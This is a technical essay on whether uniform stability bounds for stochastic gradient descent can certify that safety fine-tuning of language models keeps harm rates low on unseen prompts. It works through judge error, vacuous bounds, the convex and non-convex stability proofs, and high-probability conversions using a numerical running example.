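# Can uniform stability bounds for stochastic gradient descent certify that safety training generalises to unseen prompts?

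## What a certificate for safety training would have to say

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats until the response ends. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. Pretraining does little to make a model decline a request for help with a crime, so developers then add safety fine-tuning, which trains it to refuse harmful requests.

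Safety fine-tuning has two main forms. In the supervised form, the developer pairs each harmful prompt with a refusal and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behaviour) to make that refusal more probable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the usual training objective, which is to minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each word of the target response, summed over the words and averaged over the training set. In the other form, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable.

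*Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which making refusals about 5% of the training examples was often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Such figures are measured on test prompts. The question is whether a theorem about the training procedure could support such a figure, so that a developer could certify the model's behaviour on prompts nobody has tried.

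### Training risk, population risk and the gap between them

Suppose the developer has n training prompts, z₁ to zₙ. Learning theory assumes that they are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that the developer drew each one separately from a single fixed distribution, P. Real prompt collections fit this assumption poorly because they can include, for example, fifty rewordings of one request, which are not independent draws.

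A loss f(w; z) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly a model with parameters w does on prompt z. Two averages of it matter:

Training risk: R_S(w) = (1/n) × [f(w; z₁) + … + f(w; zₙ)]

Population risk: R(w) = the expected value of f(w; z) for a new prompt z from P

The developer can estimate the training risk as accurately as time allows. Users experience the population risk, if their prompts come from P. The generalisation gap is the population risk minus the training risk, and it can be large. For example, a model that memorised its training prompts and refused exactly those would have zero training risk, but it would respond to every other prompt as it did before safety training.

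Most fine-tuning uses some variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At step t the algorithm picks one training example, computes the gradient of the training objective on it (the direction in which the objective rises fastest), and moves the parameters a small distance the other way:

w_{t+1} = w_t − α_t × (gradient on the chosen example)

Here α_t is the step size. The algorithm may pick an example at random each time, or shuffle the examples once and cycle through them. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016) proved results for both schemes, including for several passes over the data. Most earlier guarantees for SGD had allowed only one pass.

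The argument rests on uniform stability, which means roughly that swapping one training example barely changes the trained model's expected loss on any prompt. Stability bounds are attractive for language models because they depend on how the training algorithm behaves, and the number of parameters does not appear in them directly. Classical bounds grow with the variety of models that a network could represent, and *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) says that many such bounds are useless for language models because these models have an immense number of parameters.

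### Harm as a probability

For safety training the natural loss is the probability that the model's response to a prompt is harmful. Let h(y; z) be 1 if a judge labels response y to prompt z harmful, and 0 otherwise. Then

f(w; z) = the probability that h(y; z) = 1, when the model with parameters w samples y in response to z.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk of a single query this way. The average of this risk over prompts is the harm rate.

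It would be simpler to sample one response per prompt and record a yes or a no, but the verdict would then depend on chance. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts under twenty combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is). Depending on the model, the responses to 18% to 28% of prompts varied between refusal, partial answer and compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, a single response matched the verdict from many samples 92.5% of the time.

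Always taking the most probable next word removes most of the randomness from a model's responses, but it also hides most of the risk. When Angell and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B on 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one. This does not mean that 74% of the responses were harmful. If the loss is the probability of a harmful answer, a request that draws one in 10,000 tries has a loss of only about 0.0001, which can't be recorded by marking a single response as harmful or safe.

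Stability bounds for SGD need a limit on how fast the loss changes with the parameters (the Lipschitz constant, L). This is another reason to certify the total probability of harmful responses rather than a yes/no verdict on the single most probable response. A small change in the parameters changes the total probability only slightly, but it can flip the verdict from 0 to 1 when two words swap places in the ranking, so the verdict has no finite L. SGD still trains on cross-entropy while the certificate concerns the harm rate, so any proof has to connect the two.

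The harm rate also does not count refusals of harmless requests. A model that refuses every request has a harm rate of zero, so developers have to measure these refusals separately.

### What a mistaken judge does

The judge is usually another language model, and it makes mistakes. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, who treat certification as showing that a failure rate lies below a threshold, describe the effect with two numbers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless ones it flags by mistake. Then

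judged harm rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true harm rate.

If a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, a model with a true harm rate of 1% gets a judged rate of 2.9%, and a model that never responds harmfully still gets 2%. A lenient judge makes the more dangerous error of underestimating harm. If it catches 60% of harmful responses and never flags a harmless one, a true rate of 5% looks like 3%.

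The developer can correct the judged rate by solving the formula for the true rate, after estimating the judge's two error rates from a sample of responses that people have also labelled. This correction divides by TPR − FPR, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that it becomes unstable when that difference is small. When Mistral Large graded another model's answers to biology questions in one of Fiedler's tests, the difference was 0.094. Dividing by 0.094 multiplies any error in the judged rate more than tenfold. Safety judges may have the same problem, although spotting harm is a different task from grading biology answers. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89.1% of labels.

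Fine-tuning can make a model's responses incoherent and the judge's safety verdicts on them unreliable. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) includes examples of this. It also scores harmfulness and compliance separately, since a model can comply with a request without producing anything dangerous.

A stability theorem holds however accurate the judge is, because the judge's verdict defines the loss. The certificate therefore covers only harm as the judge scores it. Extending it to actual harm requires human labels and a second statistical argument, which has its own chance of failure.

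### The certificate in full

The claim a developer would want to make is this:

> With probability at least 1 − δ, the harm rate of the trained model on a new prompt from distribution P is at most its harm rate on the training prompts plus B.

The certificate would have to say that R(w) ≤ R_S(w) + B, where B is a specific number that the developer can compute. Nagarajan and Kolter, in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, define generalisation error as the smallest B for which this inequality holds with probability 1 − δ. If the training harm rate is 1% and B is 0.03 at δ = 0.05, the developer may state with 95% confidence that the harm rate on new prompts from P is at most 4%. That 4% is an average, so it could describe a model that responds harmfully to every prompt 4% of the time, or one that always responds harmfully to 4% of prompts and never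 to the rest.

A certificate for safety training would have to identify the model it covers, and it would be of limited use if nobody deploys that model. Some of the best-known bounds for language models apply to a compressed version. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites a bound for LLaMA 2 that holds for a version with its parameters rounded to two bits each, and need not hold for the original.

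The choice of P needs at least as much scrutiny. P has to include everything about the input that affects the response, including the instructions a company places before the user's words. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports results on harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of them without a system prompt and 99.53% on the claude.ai website, with the company's instructions in place. The same parameters therefore had harm rates of about 5.3% and 0.5%. The mix of requests matters just as much. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a model that complies with half of the harmful requests has a harm rate of only 0.05% over all traffic.

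The certificate should name the judge and state its threshold for calling a response harmful. Anthropic calls its own grading "deliberately conservative", and many of the responses it flagged discouraged drug use while giving procedural detail. A more lenient judge would have passed some of them, which would have improved the reported rate without any change to the model.

The certificate would also have to state δ, the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. This chance comes from the random sampling of training prompts and the randomness of training, and it does not measure how often the deployed model misbehaves. If a developer trains twenty models, computes a certificate for each at δ = 0.05 and publishes only the best one, that certificate guarantees nothing, because the twenty allowed chances of failure add up to 100%. Dividing δ among the runs beforehand fixes this but makes each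 B larger.

### Vacuous bounds, and bounds too weak to use

A bound is vacuous when it is no tighter than what we knew without it. Nagarajan and Kolter use the simplest test, which is whether a bound on an error rate is below 1. A harm rate cannot exceed 100%, so if R_S(w) + B is 1 or more, the certificate is true but adds no information.

Safety training calls for a second, stricter test because the model's harm rate is already below 1 before the training begins. The certified bound must be below that initial rate. Suppose the model gave harmful responses to 40% of prompts from P before safety training. A certificate that the trained model's harm rate is below 60% would pass the first test without showing that the training helped. The developer can easily estimate the initial rate by running the model on the training prompts before fine-tuning. This gives a fair estimate of its harm rate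 on P as long as those prompts played no part in the model's earlier training.

A certificate that passes both tests may still be too weak to act on. A guarantee of at most 10%, down from 40%, is informative, but at a thousand harmful requests a day it still allows a hundred harmful answers. Anthropic's card offers an explanation for a shortfall of less than two percentage points against an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, and a certificate with B = 0.1 could not detect a difference that small. A heavily used model needs an even tighter guarantee. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can look safe in a small trial and still give out dangerous information over billions of requests. Angell and colleagues calculate that a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query would produce about one harmful output a day, on average, at a million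 queries a day.

### A running example

The numbers from here on come from a hypothetical training run. A developer has n = 10,000 harmful prompts from P, each paired with a refusal, and makes three passes over them one example at a time, for a total of T = 30,000 steps. The allowed chance of failure is δ = 0.05.

Training on 10,000 prompts for three passes is realistic. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) used 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones to train a model to refuse. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) used three passes for its refusal training, but on only 160 examples, with small batches and a more elaborate optimiser than plain SGD. With 10,000 prompts, sampling one response to each is enough to estimate the training harm rate to within about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, and sampling a hundred responses to each reduces that margin to about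 0.12. The training harm rate is therefore easy to estimate, and the strength of the certificate depends almost entirely on B.

For new prompts from P, stability bounds are sound theorems but do not yet give a usable certificate for ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) reports that stability constants derived by hand give vacuous bounds even for small networks. The paper's own computer-verified bounds are much tighter, but they extend only to a classifier trained on top of a language model, and they limit the average gap over possible training sets. For prompts from any other distribution, even a B of zero would certify nothing, because the theorem covers only P.

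## How a stability bound for stochastic gradient descent is derived

Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff introduced uniform stability in *Stability and Generalization* (2002) and applied it to algorithms that find the exact minimum of a penalised training objective. In fine-tuning, the developer runs SGD for a limited number of steps, which does not reach an exact minimum. Hardt and colleagues extended the idea to this case by showing first that a stable algorithm has a small generalisation gap on average, and then that SGD is stable when its steps are small and few enough.

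### Uniform stability and the swap argument

Write A(S) for the parameters that a training algorithm A produces from a training set S. Take two training sets, S and S′, that are identical except in one position. Then

ε_stab = the largest value of E[f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z)] over all such pairs S, S′ and all prompts z.

The expectation E averages over the randomness of training, such as the order in which SGD picks the examples. The maximum covers every possible training set and every prompt, however unlikely.

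An algorithm that ignores its data and returns the pretrained model has ε_stab = 0. An algorithm that only memorises its training prompts has ε_stab = 1 if the pretrained model always complied with some harmful prompt, because putting that prompt into the training set changes the loss on it from 1 to 0. The first algorithm has no generalisation gap, but it doesn't make the model any safer. Stability limits only the gap, so the developer also needs a low training risk.

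The theorem is that the expected generalisation gap is at most ε_stab. For the proof, the developer draws n training prompts, z₁ to zₙ, from P, and we imagine n spare prompts, z′₁ to z′ₙ, also drawn from P. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the training set with zᵢ replaced by z′ᵢ.

The spare prompt z′ᵢ played no part in training A(S), so the expected loss of A(S) on z′ᵢ equals the expected population risk. The training risk is the average loss of A(S) on prompts such as zᵢ, which it did train on. Since zᵢ and z′ᵢ are independent draws from the same distribution, exchanging their names changes no expected value. After the exchange, the expected training loss in position i is the expected loss of A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) on z′ᵢ. Both risks are now losses on the same prompt, and subtracting one from the other gives

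expected gap = the average over i of E[f(A(S); z′ᵢ) − f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′ᵢ)].

Each term compares two models on a single prompt, and the models' training sets differ in one position. By definition, no term exceeds ε_stab, so the average doesn't either.

The proof can exchange the names zᵢ and z′ᵢ only because both examples are drawn from P. If the new prompts came from another distribution, for example one of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) invented after training, the two examples would not be interchangeable and the proof would fail. The definition of ε_stab covers every prompt, including jailbreaks, but for a jailbreak it implies only that no single training example had much influence on the expected loss, which may still be high.

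### How far apart two training runs drift

The proof compares two imaginary runs of SGD, one on S and one on S′, because nobody can compute ε_stab by trying every pair of training sets. Both runs start from the same pretrained parameters and pick the same positions in the same order, so they use different examples only when they pick the changed one. Let δ_t be the distance between their parameters after t steps, with δ₀ = 0. Since L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, the final losses on any prompt differ by at most L × δ_T, so bounding the expected value of δ_T also bounds ε_stab.

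If SGD picks examples at random, each step has a 1/n chance of using the changed example. When that happens, each run moves by at most α_tL, because L limits the size of the gradient. In the worst case the two runs move in opposite directions, which adds 2α_tL to the distance between them.

On all other steps the two runs use the same example, but the distance can still change because the runs compute the gradient at different parameters. Hardt and colleagues call an update η-expansive if it multiplies the distance between two points by at most η. Their growth recursion is

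δ_{t+1} ≤ η × δ_t, if the example is the same in both sets,

δ_{t+1} ≤ min(η, 1) × δ_t + 2α_tL, if it is the changed example.

The value of η depends on the shape of the loss. After an ordinary step, the difference between the two runs is the old difference minus α times the difference between their gradients. Smoothness limits the difference between the gradients to βδ_t, so η is at most 1 + αβ.

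Whether the distance grows depends on which way the loss curves. Take a single parameter w and the loss (k/2)w², whose gradient is kw. A gradient step of size α multiplies the distance between two runs by |1 − αk|. If k is positive, the loss is a valley and the runs move closer together, unless the step is so large that αk ≥ 2. If k is negative, the loss is a hilltop and the distance grows by a factor of 1 + α|k| at every step.

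The theorems that follow contain L² because L limits how far an update on the changed example can move the two runs' parameters apart, and also converts the distance between those parameters into a difference in loss. Hardt and colleagues use the same loss for training and evaluation. A developer who trains on cross-entropy and certifies the harm rate can replace L² with the product of the Lipschitz constants of the cross-entropy and the harm rate. The conditions on curvature then apply only to the cross-entropy, but the developer has to find both constants.

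### Convex losses

A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. This rules out hilltops, and for step sizes up to 2/β the expansion factor is 1. Ordinary steps therefore never push the runs apart, and only the changed example contributes:

E[δ_{t+1}] ≤ E[δ_t] + 2α_tL/n.

Adding up all T steps and multiplying by L gives the first theorem:

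ε_stab ≤ (2L²/n) × (α₁ + … + α_T).

In the running example, n = 10,000 and T = 30,000. With L = 1 and a step size of 0.01, the step sizes add up to 300, so the bound is 2 × 300/10,000 = 0.06. In three passes, SGD uses the changed example three times on average, and each use adds at most 0.02 to the distance, which also gives 0.06.

The second calculation doesn't involve n, so the bound would still be 0.06 if the developer collected 100,000 prompts and again made three passes with steps of 0.01. With a convex loss, extra data tightens the bound only if the developer also takes smaller steps or makes fewer passes.

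A bound of 0.06 would be useful. If the harm rate was 40% before training and averages 1% on the training prompts afterwards, the average harm rate on new prompts from P is at most 7%. This limit applies to the average over all the training sets the developer might have drawn, not yet to any one trained model. A bigger obstacle is that a neural network's loss is not a convex function of its parameters.

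### Strongly convex losses

A loss is strongly convex with constant μ if it curves upwards in every direction at least as much as (μ/2)w² does. Developers usually get this property by adding a penalty of (μ/2) × ‖w‖² to a convex loss, which pulls the parameters towards zero. For a constant step size α of at most 1/β, an ordinary step now shrinks the distance by a factor of 1 − αμ, and the recursion becomes

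E[δ_{t+1}] ≤ (1 − αμ) × E[δ_t] + 2αL/n.

The shrinkage is proportional to the distance, while the push from the changed example stays the same. The two balance at a distance of 2L/(μn), and the expected distance can't rise above that level however long training lasts. Multiplying by L gives

ε_stab ≤ 2L²/(μn).

The number of steps has dropped out, and the bound now falls in proportion to n even when the number of passes is fixed.

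A strongly convex loss gets steeper without limit as the parameters move away from its minimum, so it has no finite L over the whole space. Hardt and colleagues therefore confine the parameters to a bounded convex region by moving them to the nearest point in it after each step. This projection never increases the distance between two runs. The L in the formula is the largest gradient norm within the region, including the gradient of the penalty.

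### Non-convex losses and the burn-in

Without convexity, ordinary steps can multiply the distance by 1 + α_tβ. Over thousands of steps, the product of these factors is roughly e raised to the power of β times the sum of the step sizes. Hardt and colleagues limit this product by requiring step sizes that never increase and never exceed c/t at step t, for some constant c. The sum of 1/t up to step T grows only like the logarithm of T, so the distance grows by a factor of at most about (T/t₀)^(βc) between step t₀ and step T.

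The two runs are identical until SGD first uses the changed example. The factor is largest when t₀ is small, so the runs can diverge most if SGD uses that example early, when the steps are also largest. But early use is unlikely, since the chance that SGD uses the changed example in its first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n.

The proof therefore treats the first t₀ steps as a burn-in and considers two cases. If SGD uses the changed example during the burn-in, the proof makes no attempt to follow the runs, and just counts the difference in loss as 1, the largest it can be. Otherwise the distance is still zero at step t₀, and the recursion applies from there with less time left and smaller steps. Together the two cases give

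ε_stab ≤ t₀/n + [2L²/(β(n − 1))] × (T/t₀)^(βc).

A longer burn-in raises the first term and lowers the second. The proof is free to choose t₀, which is only a device for the calculation and not a setting of the training run. The best choice is close to (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) × T^(βc/(βc+1)), and it leads to the third theorem:

ε_stab ≤ [(1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1)] × (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) × T^(βc/(βc+1)).

The running example uses L = 1, β = 10 and c = 0.1, so βc = 1. The best burn-in is 77 steps. The chance of using the changed example in those steps is about 0.8%, and the drift after step 77 contributes about the same amount, which gives a bound of about 0.015. With a burn-in of one step, the bound would be 0.60.

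Raising c to 1 increases the bound to about 1.4, which is vacuous. The table shows how the bound reaches this value, with L = 1 and β = 10 throughout.

| c | βc | Power of T in the bound | Best burn-in (steps) | Bound on ε_stab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 77 | 0.015 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.67 | 711 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.83 | 5,382 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 12,516 | 1.4 |

In the last row, the best burn-in is longer than a full pass over the 10,000 prompts. The lemma used to prove the theorem does not allow a burn-in that long, and a shorter one gives a larger bound.

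The bound depends strongly on the product βc because βc is the exponent on the growth factor. A loss with β = 100 and steps of 0.01/t therefore gives the same power of T as one with β = 10 and steps of 0.1/t. Ignoring constants, the bound stays below 1 as long as T is below n^(1 + 1/(βc)). For n = 10,000, that allows 100 million steps if βc = 1. If βc = 10, it allows about 25,000 steps, or two and a half passes over the data, which is fewer than the three in the running example.

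The non-convex bound of 0.015 is smaller than the convex bound of 0.06 because its step sizes add up to much less over the run. Steps of 0.1/t add up to only 1.1, nearly half of it from the first hundred steps, while steps of 0.01 add up to 300. With L = 1, steps of 0.1/t can't move the parameters further than 1.1 in total. For a convex loss, the same steps would give a bound of about 0.0002, so the lack of convexity makes the bound roughly seventy times larger. A developer can always get a small bound from the third theorem by choosing a small c, but then the model may hardly learn to refuse.

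### How tight the bounds are

For convex losses, SGD can be as unstable as the first theorem's bound allows, so a better proof could not lower the bound in general. An example is the convex loss f(w; z) = zw, with a single parameter w and values of z between −L and L. Two runs use training sets that differ in one example, which is z = L in one set and z = −L in the other. The gradient is z for every w, so steps on shared examples leave the distance between the runs unchanged. Each use of the differing example adds exactly 2α_tL to that distance, and the expected difference in loss at z = L equals the bound.

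*Stability of SGD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) constructs an example in which ε_stab is at least L/(2n) times the sum of the step sizes, using a loss that is quadratic near the starting point and linear further out. At L = 1 this is a quarter of the upper bound, or 0.015 in the running example. For strongly convex losses, the paper proves that ε_stab can be at least 1/(16μn), which has the same dependence on n and μ as the upper bound. Improving the convex formulas by more than a constant factor therefore requires further assumptions about the loss or the data.

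These examples are deliberately extreme. In the convex one, the changed training example is orthogonal to all the others, so none of them corrects its effect. Zhang and colleagues call this a corner case in the version they published in 2022. They also point out that the convex bound suggests generalisation gets steadily worse with longer training, which does not usually happen in practice.

For non-convex losses with steps of c/t, they claim to improve Hardt and colleagues' bound from order T^(βc/(βc+1))/n to order T^(βc)/n^(1+βc). In the running example with c = 0.1, the 2021 version for shuffled data would lower the bound from 0.015 to 0.0006.

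But the proof has a doubtful step. It sums over the step at which SGD first uses the changed example, giving each step probability 1/n, and for each one it inserts a limit on the distance that contains another factor of 1/n. That limit applies to a run that has not yet used the changed example and has a 1/n chance of doing so at each later step. Once the run has used the example at step t, the distance may be 2α_tL, with no factor of 1/n. Without the extra factor, the sum is about T^(βc)/n, which is weaker than the original theorem. The 2022 version interprets the distance limit in the same way, so the improvement is best regarded as unproven. Even if proved, it would not make the bound informative in the vacuous case, because with c = 1 the claimed bound is about 12.

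Zhang and colleagues also give a lower bound for non-convex losses, but it is not directly comparable with the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, because that theorem requires the loss to stay between 0 and 1 and the loss in Zhang and colleagues' example does not. For constant step sizes, Zhang and colleagues construct a non-convex loss for which ε_stab grows exponentially with T.

Another way to improve the bound is to replace the worst case with an average. Ilja Kuzborskij and Christoph Lampert did this in 2018 by averaging over training sets drawn from P, which is enough to limit the expected gap. In their version, a quantity that depends on the average curvature at the starting point can replace β. This could help with fine-tuning, which starts from a pretrained model that may lie in a fairly flat region, but the result requires very small steps. As Zhang and colleagues restate it, c can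 be at most 1/(8β² ln T²). With β = 10 and T = 30,000, that is less than 0.0001, and the step sizes over the whole run add up to less than about 0.001.

### Losses with kinks and rounded parameters

All three theorems assume a finite smoothness constant β. A loss with a kink, where the gradient jumps, has no such constant. Kinks are common in neural networks that use the ReLU function, which outputs the larger of its input and zero.

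Two runs can move apart at a kink in the loss, even when the loss is convex and both runs use the same example. Suppose the loss is |w|, the step size is 0.01, and the runs are at 0.001 and −0.001. Each run steps across zero, to −0.009 and 0.009 respectively, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.018.

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, worked out how much this costs. Convexity still prevents the gradients from pointing the two runs away from each other, so the distance grows only through overshooting. On an ordinary step its square increases by at most 4α²L². Over T steps this adds up to a distance of at most 2αL√T. Including the changed example, they obtain

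ε_stab ≤ 4L² × (α√T + αT/n).

The second term has the same form as the bound for smooth losses. The first term doesn't shrink as n grows, and here it dominates. With L = 1 and α = 0.01, the bound for the running example is about 7, compared with 0.06 for a smooth loss. To bring the bound back down to 0.06, the developer would have to make the steps more than a hundred times smaller.

Bassily and colleagues also constructed losses for which the parameters drift apart at this rate, up to a constant factor. The construction requires at least as many parameters as the smaller of T and 1/α², which is 10,000 in the running example. Language models have far more. Taking smaller steps and training for longer can restore a good balance between fitting the data and staying stable, but their analysis uses about n² steps for this. For 10,000 prompts, that is 100 million steps, or 10,000 passes.

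Rounding causes a similar problem. Computers store parameters with limited precision, while the theorems treat them as exact real numbers. In *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, Shin and Park (2026) studied training on an evenly spaced grid, with every update rounded to the nearest grid point. Rounding can give two nearby runs different updates, so an ordinary step may increase the distance between them even when the loss is smooth and convex. The worst-case stability of SGD is still of order T/n with one parameter, but it rises to order T²/n with two or more. Language models usually train with floating-point numbers, whose spacing varies with their size, so this result doesn't give a figure for the running example. It shows that the convex theorem can fail on a real computer even when the loss meets every condition.

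Shin and Park also show that a uniform stability bound can be much larger than the gap it limits. They consider gradient descent that uses the whole training set at every step. If the average gradient is just below a rounding threshold, changing one example can push it above the threshold. One run then moves a grid point further than the other at every step, so ε_stab grows in proportion to T however large n is. But few training sets are so close to a threshold. For data with only two possible values, they prove that the expected gap is at most 2αL²T/√n, which goes to zero as n grows. A vacuous stability bound is therefore not evidence that a model generalises badly.

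### Homogeneous networks

Step sizes of c/t are the least realistic condition in the non-convex theorem, because they shrink so fast that training almost stops. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this condition for homogeneous networks. A network is H-homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number multiplies its output by that number to the power H. A plain ReLU network with three layers of weights and no constant terms is 3-homogeneous, so doubling every weight multiplies its output by eight. Deeper networks can also be 3-homogeneous if all but three of their layers rescale their weights to a fixed length.

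If such a network sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of its output, only the direction of its parameter vector w_t affects the answer, so Ma and colleagues track the direction. A step of size α_t changes the direction as much as a step of α_t × ‖w_t‖^(H−2), the effective step, would if the vector had length 1. They show that a positive loss tends to shrink the vector during training. For H = 3, the actual steps can then be of order 1/√t while the effective steps are still of order 1/t, as the stability proof requires. Over 30,000 steps, 1/√t adds up to about 345 and 1/t to about 11. When they trained an image classifier (ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10), steps of order 1/√t gave faster training and higher accuracy than steps of order 1/t.

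The theorem has several conditions. H must be greater than 2, and the loss must preserve homogeneity. On vectors of length 1, it must also have bounded values and gradients and be close to a smooth function. The labels must contain noise, so that even the best possible classifier has a positive loss, which the paper writes as σ². Throughout training, the training loss must stay above half of σ². The resulting bound is of order T^(m/(m+1))/n, where m takes the place of βc and is at least

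(4/σ²) × (largest loss + β/H).

The condition on the training loss fits safety training badly. A developer wants the model to refuse practically every training prompt, and there is little doubt about the right label for clearly harmful prompts. A small σ² makes m large, which brings the exponent of T close to 1. In the running example, with L = 1, β = 10, H = 3 and no loss above 1, even the most favourable value, σ² = 1, gives m of about 17 and a bound of about 1.9, which is above the maximum loss.

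The bound also applies to the network after its parameters have been rescaled to length 1. Rescaling does not matter for a classifier that uses only the sign of its output, but it changes a language model's word probabilities. The certificate would therefore not cover the model that the developer deploys.

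## Turning an average guarantee into one about a single trained model

ε_stab bounds the generalisation gap averaged over every training set the developer might have drawn and over every random seed (the number that fixes training's random choices, such as the order of the examples). But the developer has one training set, uses one seed and deploys one model. An average gap of zero can come from gaps of +0.3 on half of the possible training sets and −0.3 on the other half, and the developer can't tell from the training risk alone which half their set belongs to.

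The quickest way from an average to a probability is Markov's inequality, under which a quantity that is never negative exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. Feldman and Vondrák (2018) point out in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* that it doesn't apply to the gap, which can be negative. It does apply to the harm rate. In the convex version of the running example, the harm rate on new prompts was at most 7% on average, so with at least 95% probability it is at most 20 × 7% = 140%, which is useless because a rate can't exceed 100% anyway.

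### One seed instead of all of them

The definition of ε_stab averages the loss over seeds, so ε_stab can be small even when every run has a large gap between training risk and population risk. For example, a training procedure could start by tossing a coin. On heads, the model refuses all its training prompts and complies with every other prompt. On tails, it does the reverse. The expected loss on any prompt is 1/2 whatever the training set contains, so ε_stab is 0. But after heads, the training risk is 0 and the population risk is close to 1 if new prompts are almost never in the training set.

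The harm rate also averages over the random sampling of responses. This is acceptable because a deployed model samples a new response to each query, so its users experience that average. Averaging over seeds is different because the developer trains only once, and users get the model from that single run.

A claim about one model therefore needs the stronger property that training is stable with the seed held fixed. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026), on reinforcement learning from human feedback, calls the standard notion "insufficient" for a high-probability guarantee when training is random. The paper instead requires stability for all but a fraction δ′ of seeds, which raises the probability that the guarantee fails from δ to δ + δ′.

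How much weaker the guarantee becomes for a single model depends on how SGD picks its examples. Feldman and Vondrák (2019) work this out for smooth convex losses in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*. If SGD shuffles the data, it uses each example once per pass, so three passes with steps of 0.01 give a stability of 0.06 for every seed, the same as the average. If SGD picks examples at random, it uses each one three times on average, but the most-used of 10,000 examples usually comes up 11 or 12 times. With about 97% probability, no example comes up more than 13 times, so the stability for a fixed seed is at most 2 × 13 × 0.01 = 0.26.

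The non-convex theorem does much worse once the seed is fixed. Its burn-in argument assumes that SGD is unlikely to reach the changed example early. But a fixed seed determines which example comes first, and uniform stability must also cover a change to that example. In the running example with c = 0.1, the first step can separate the two runs by 0.2, and the remaining steps can multiply that distance by about 15,000. The bound of 0.015 therefore applies only to the average over seeds. SGD with shrinking steps does satisfy a weaker, averaged form of stability, but *Boosting the Confidence of Generalization for L₂-Stable Randomized Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes whether this form can give equally strong guarantees as an open problem.

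Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005), in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, took another route. They keep the seed-averaged definition but also limit the effect of each random choice. If changing one of T independent choices alters the loss on any prompt by at most ρ, their bound gains the term

√(2T) × ρ × √ln(2/δ).

With a convex loss, picking a different example at one step moves the final parameters by at most 0.02, so ρ = 0.02. The extra term is then 245 × 0.02 × 1.92 = 9.4, which makes the bound vacuous even without the other terms.

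The conversions below hold for a fixed seed, with ε_stab measured at that seed. A developer who knows only the seed-averaged ε_stab can still use them, but then both the training risk and the certified harm rate are averages over seeds.

### The first conversion

In 2002, Bousquet and Elisseeff used McDiarmid's inequality to prove a high-probability bound for stable algorithms. By this inequality, if changing any one of a function's n independent inputs never alters its value by more than c, the value exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/(nc²)).

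Here the inputs are the n training prompts and the function is the generalisation gap. Swapping one prompt changes the population risk by at most ε_stab. It changes the training risk by at most ε_stab + 1/n, because the model shifts slightly and one of the n losses now belongs to a different prompt. So c = 2ε_stab + 1/n. The mean gap is at most ε_stab, and setting the probability equal to δ gives

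gap ≤ ε_stab + (2nε_stab + 1) × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Bousquet and Elisseeff's own formula has 2 and 4 where this one has 1 and 2, because they define stability by removing an example, and a swap is a removal plus an addition. For the running example the square root is √(2.996/20,000) = 0.01224. With ε_stab = 1/n = 0.0001,

swap version: 0.0001 + (2 + 1) × 0.01224 = 0.037

published version: 0.0002 + (4 + 1) × 0.01224 = 0.061.

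Either would make a good certificate. But with ε_stab = 0.01, the bracket grows from 3 to 201 in the swap version and from 5 to 401 in the published one, and the bounds become 2.5 and 4.9. The swap bound stays below 1 only if ε_stab is below about 0.004. The two values of ε_stab that looked promising as averages, 0.06 for a convex loss and 0.015 for a non-convex one, give swap bounds of about 15 and almost 4.

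Bousquet and Elisseeff remark that the bound is tight when stability is of order 1/n. For a smooth convex loss with L = 1, achieving ε_stab = 1/n requires step sizes that sum to only 0.5 over the whole run, compared with 300 in the example with steps of 0.01.

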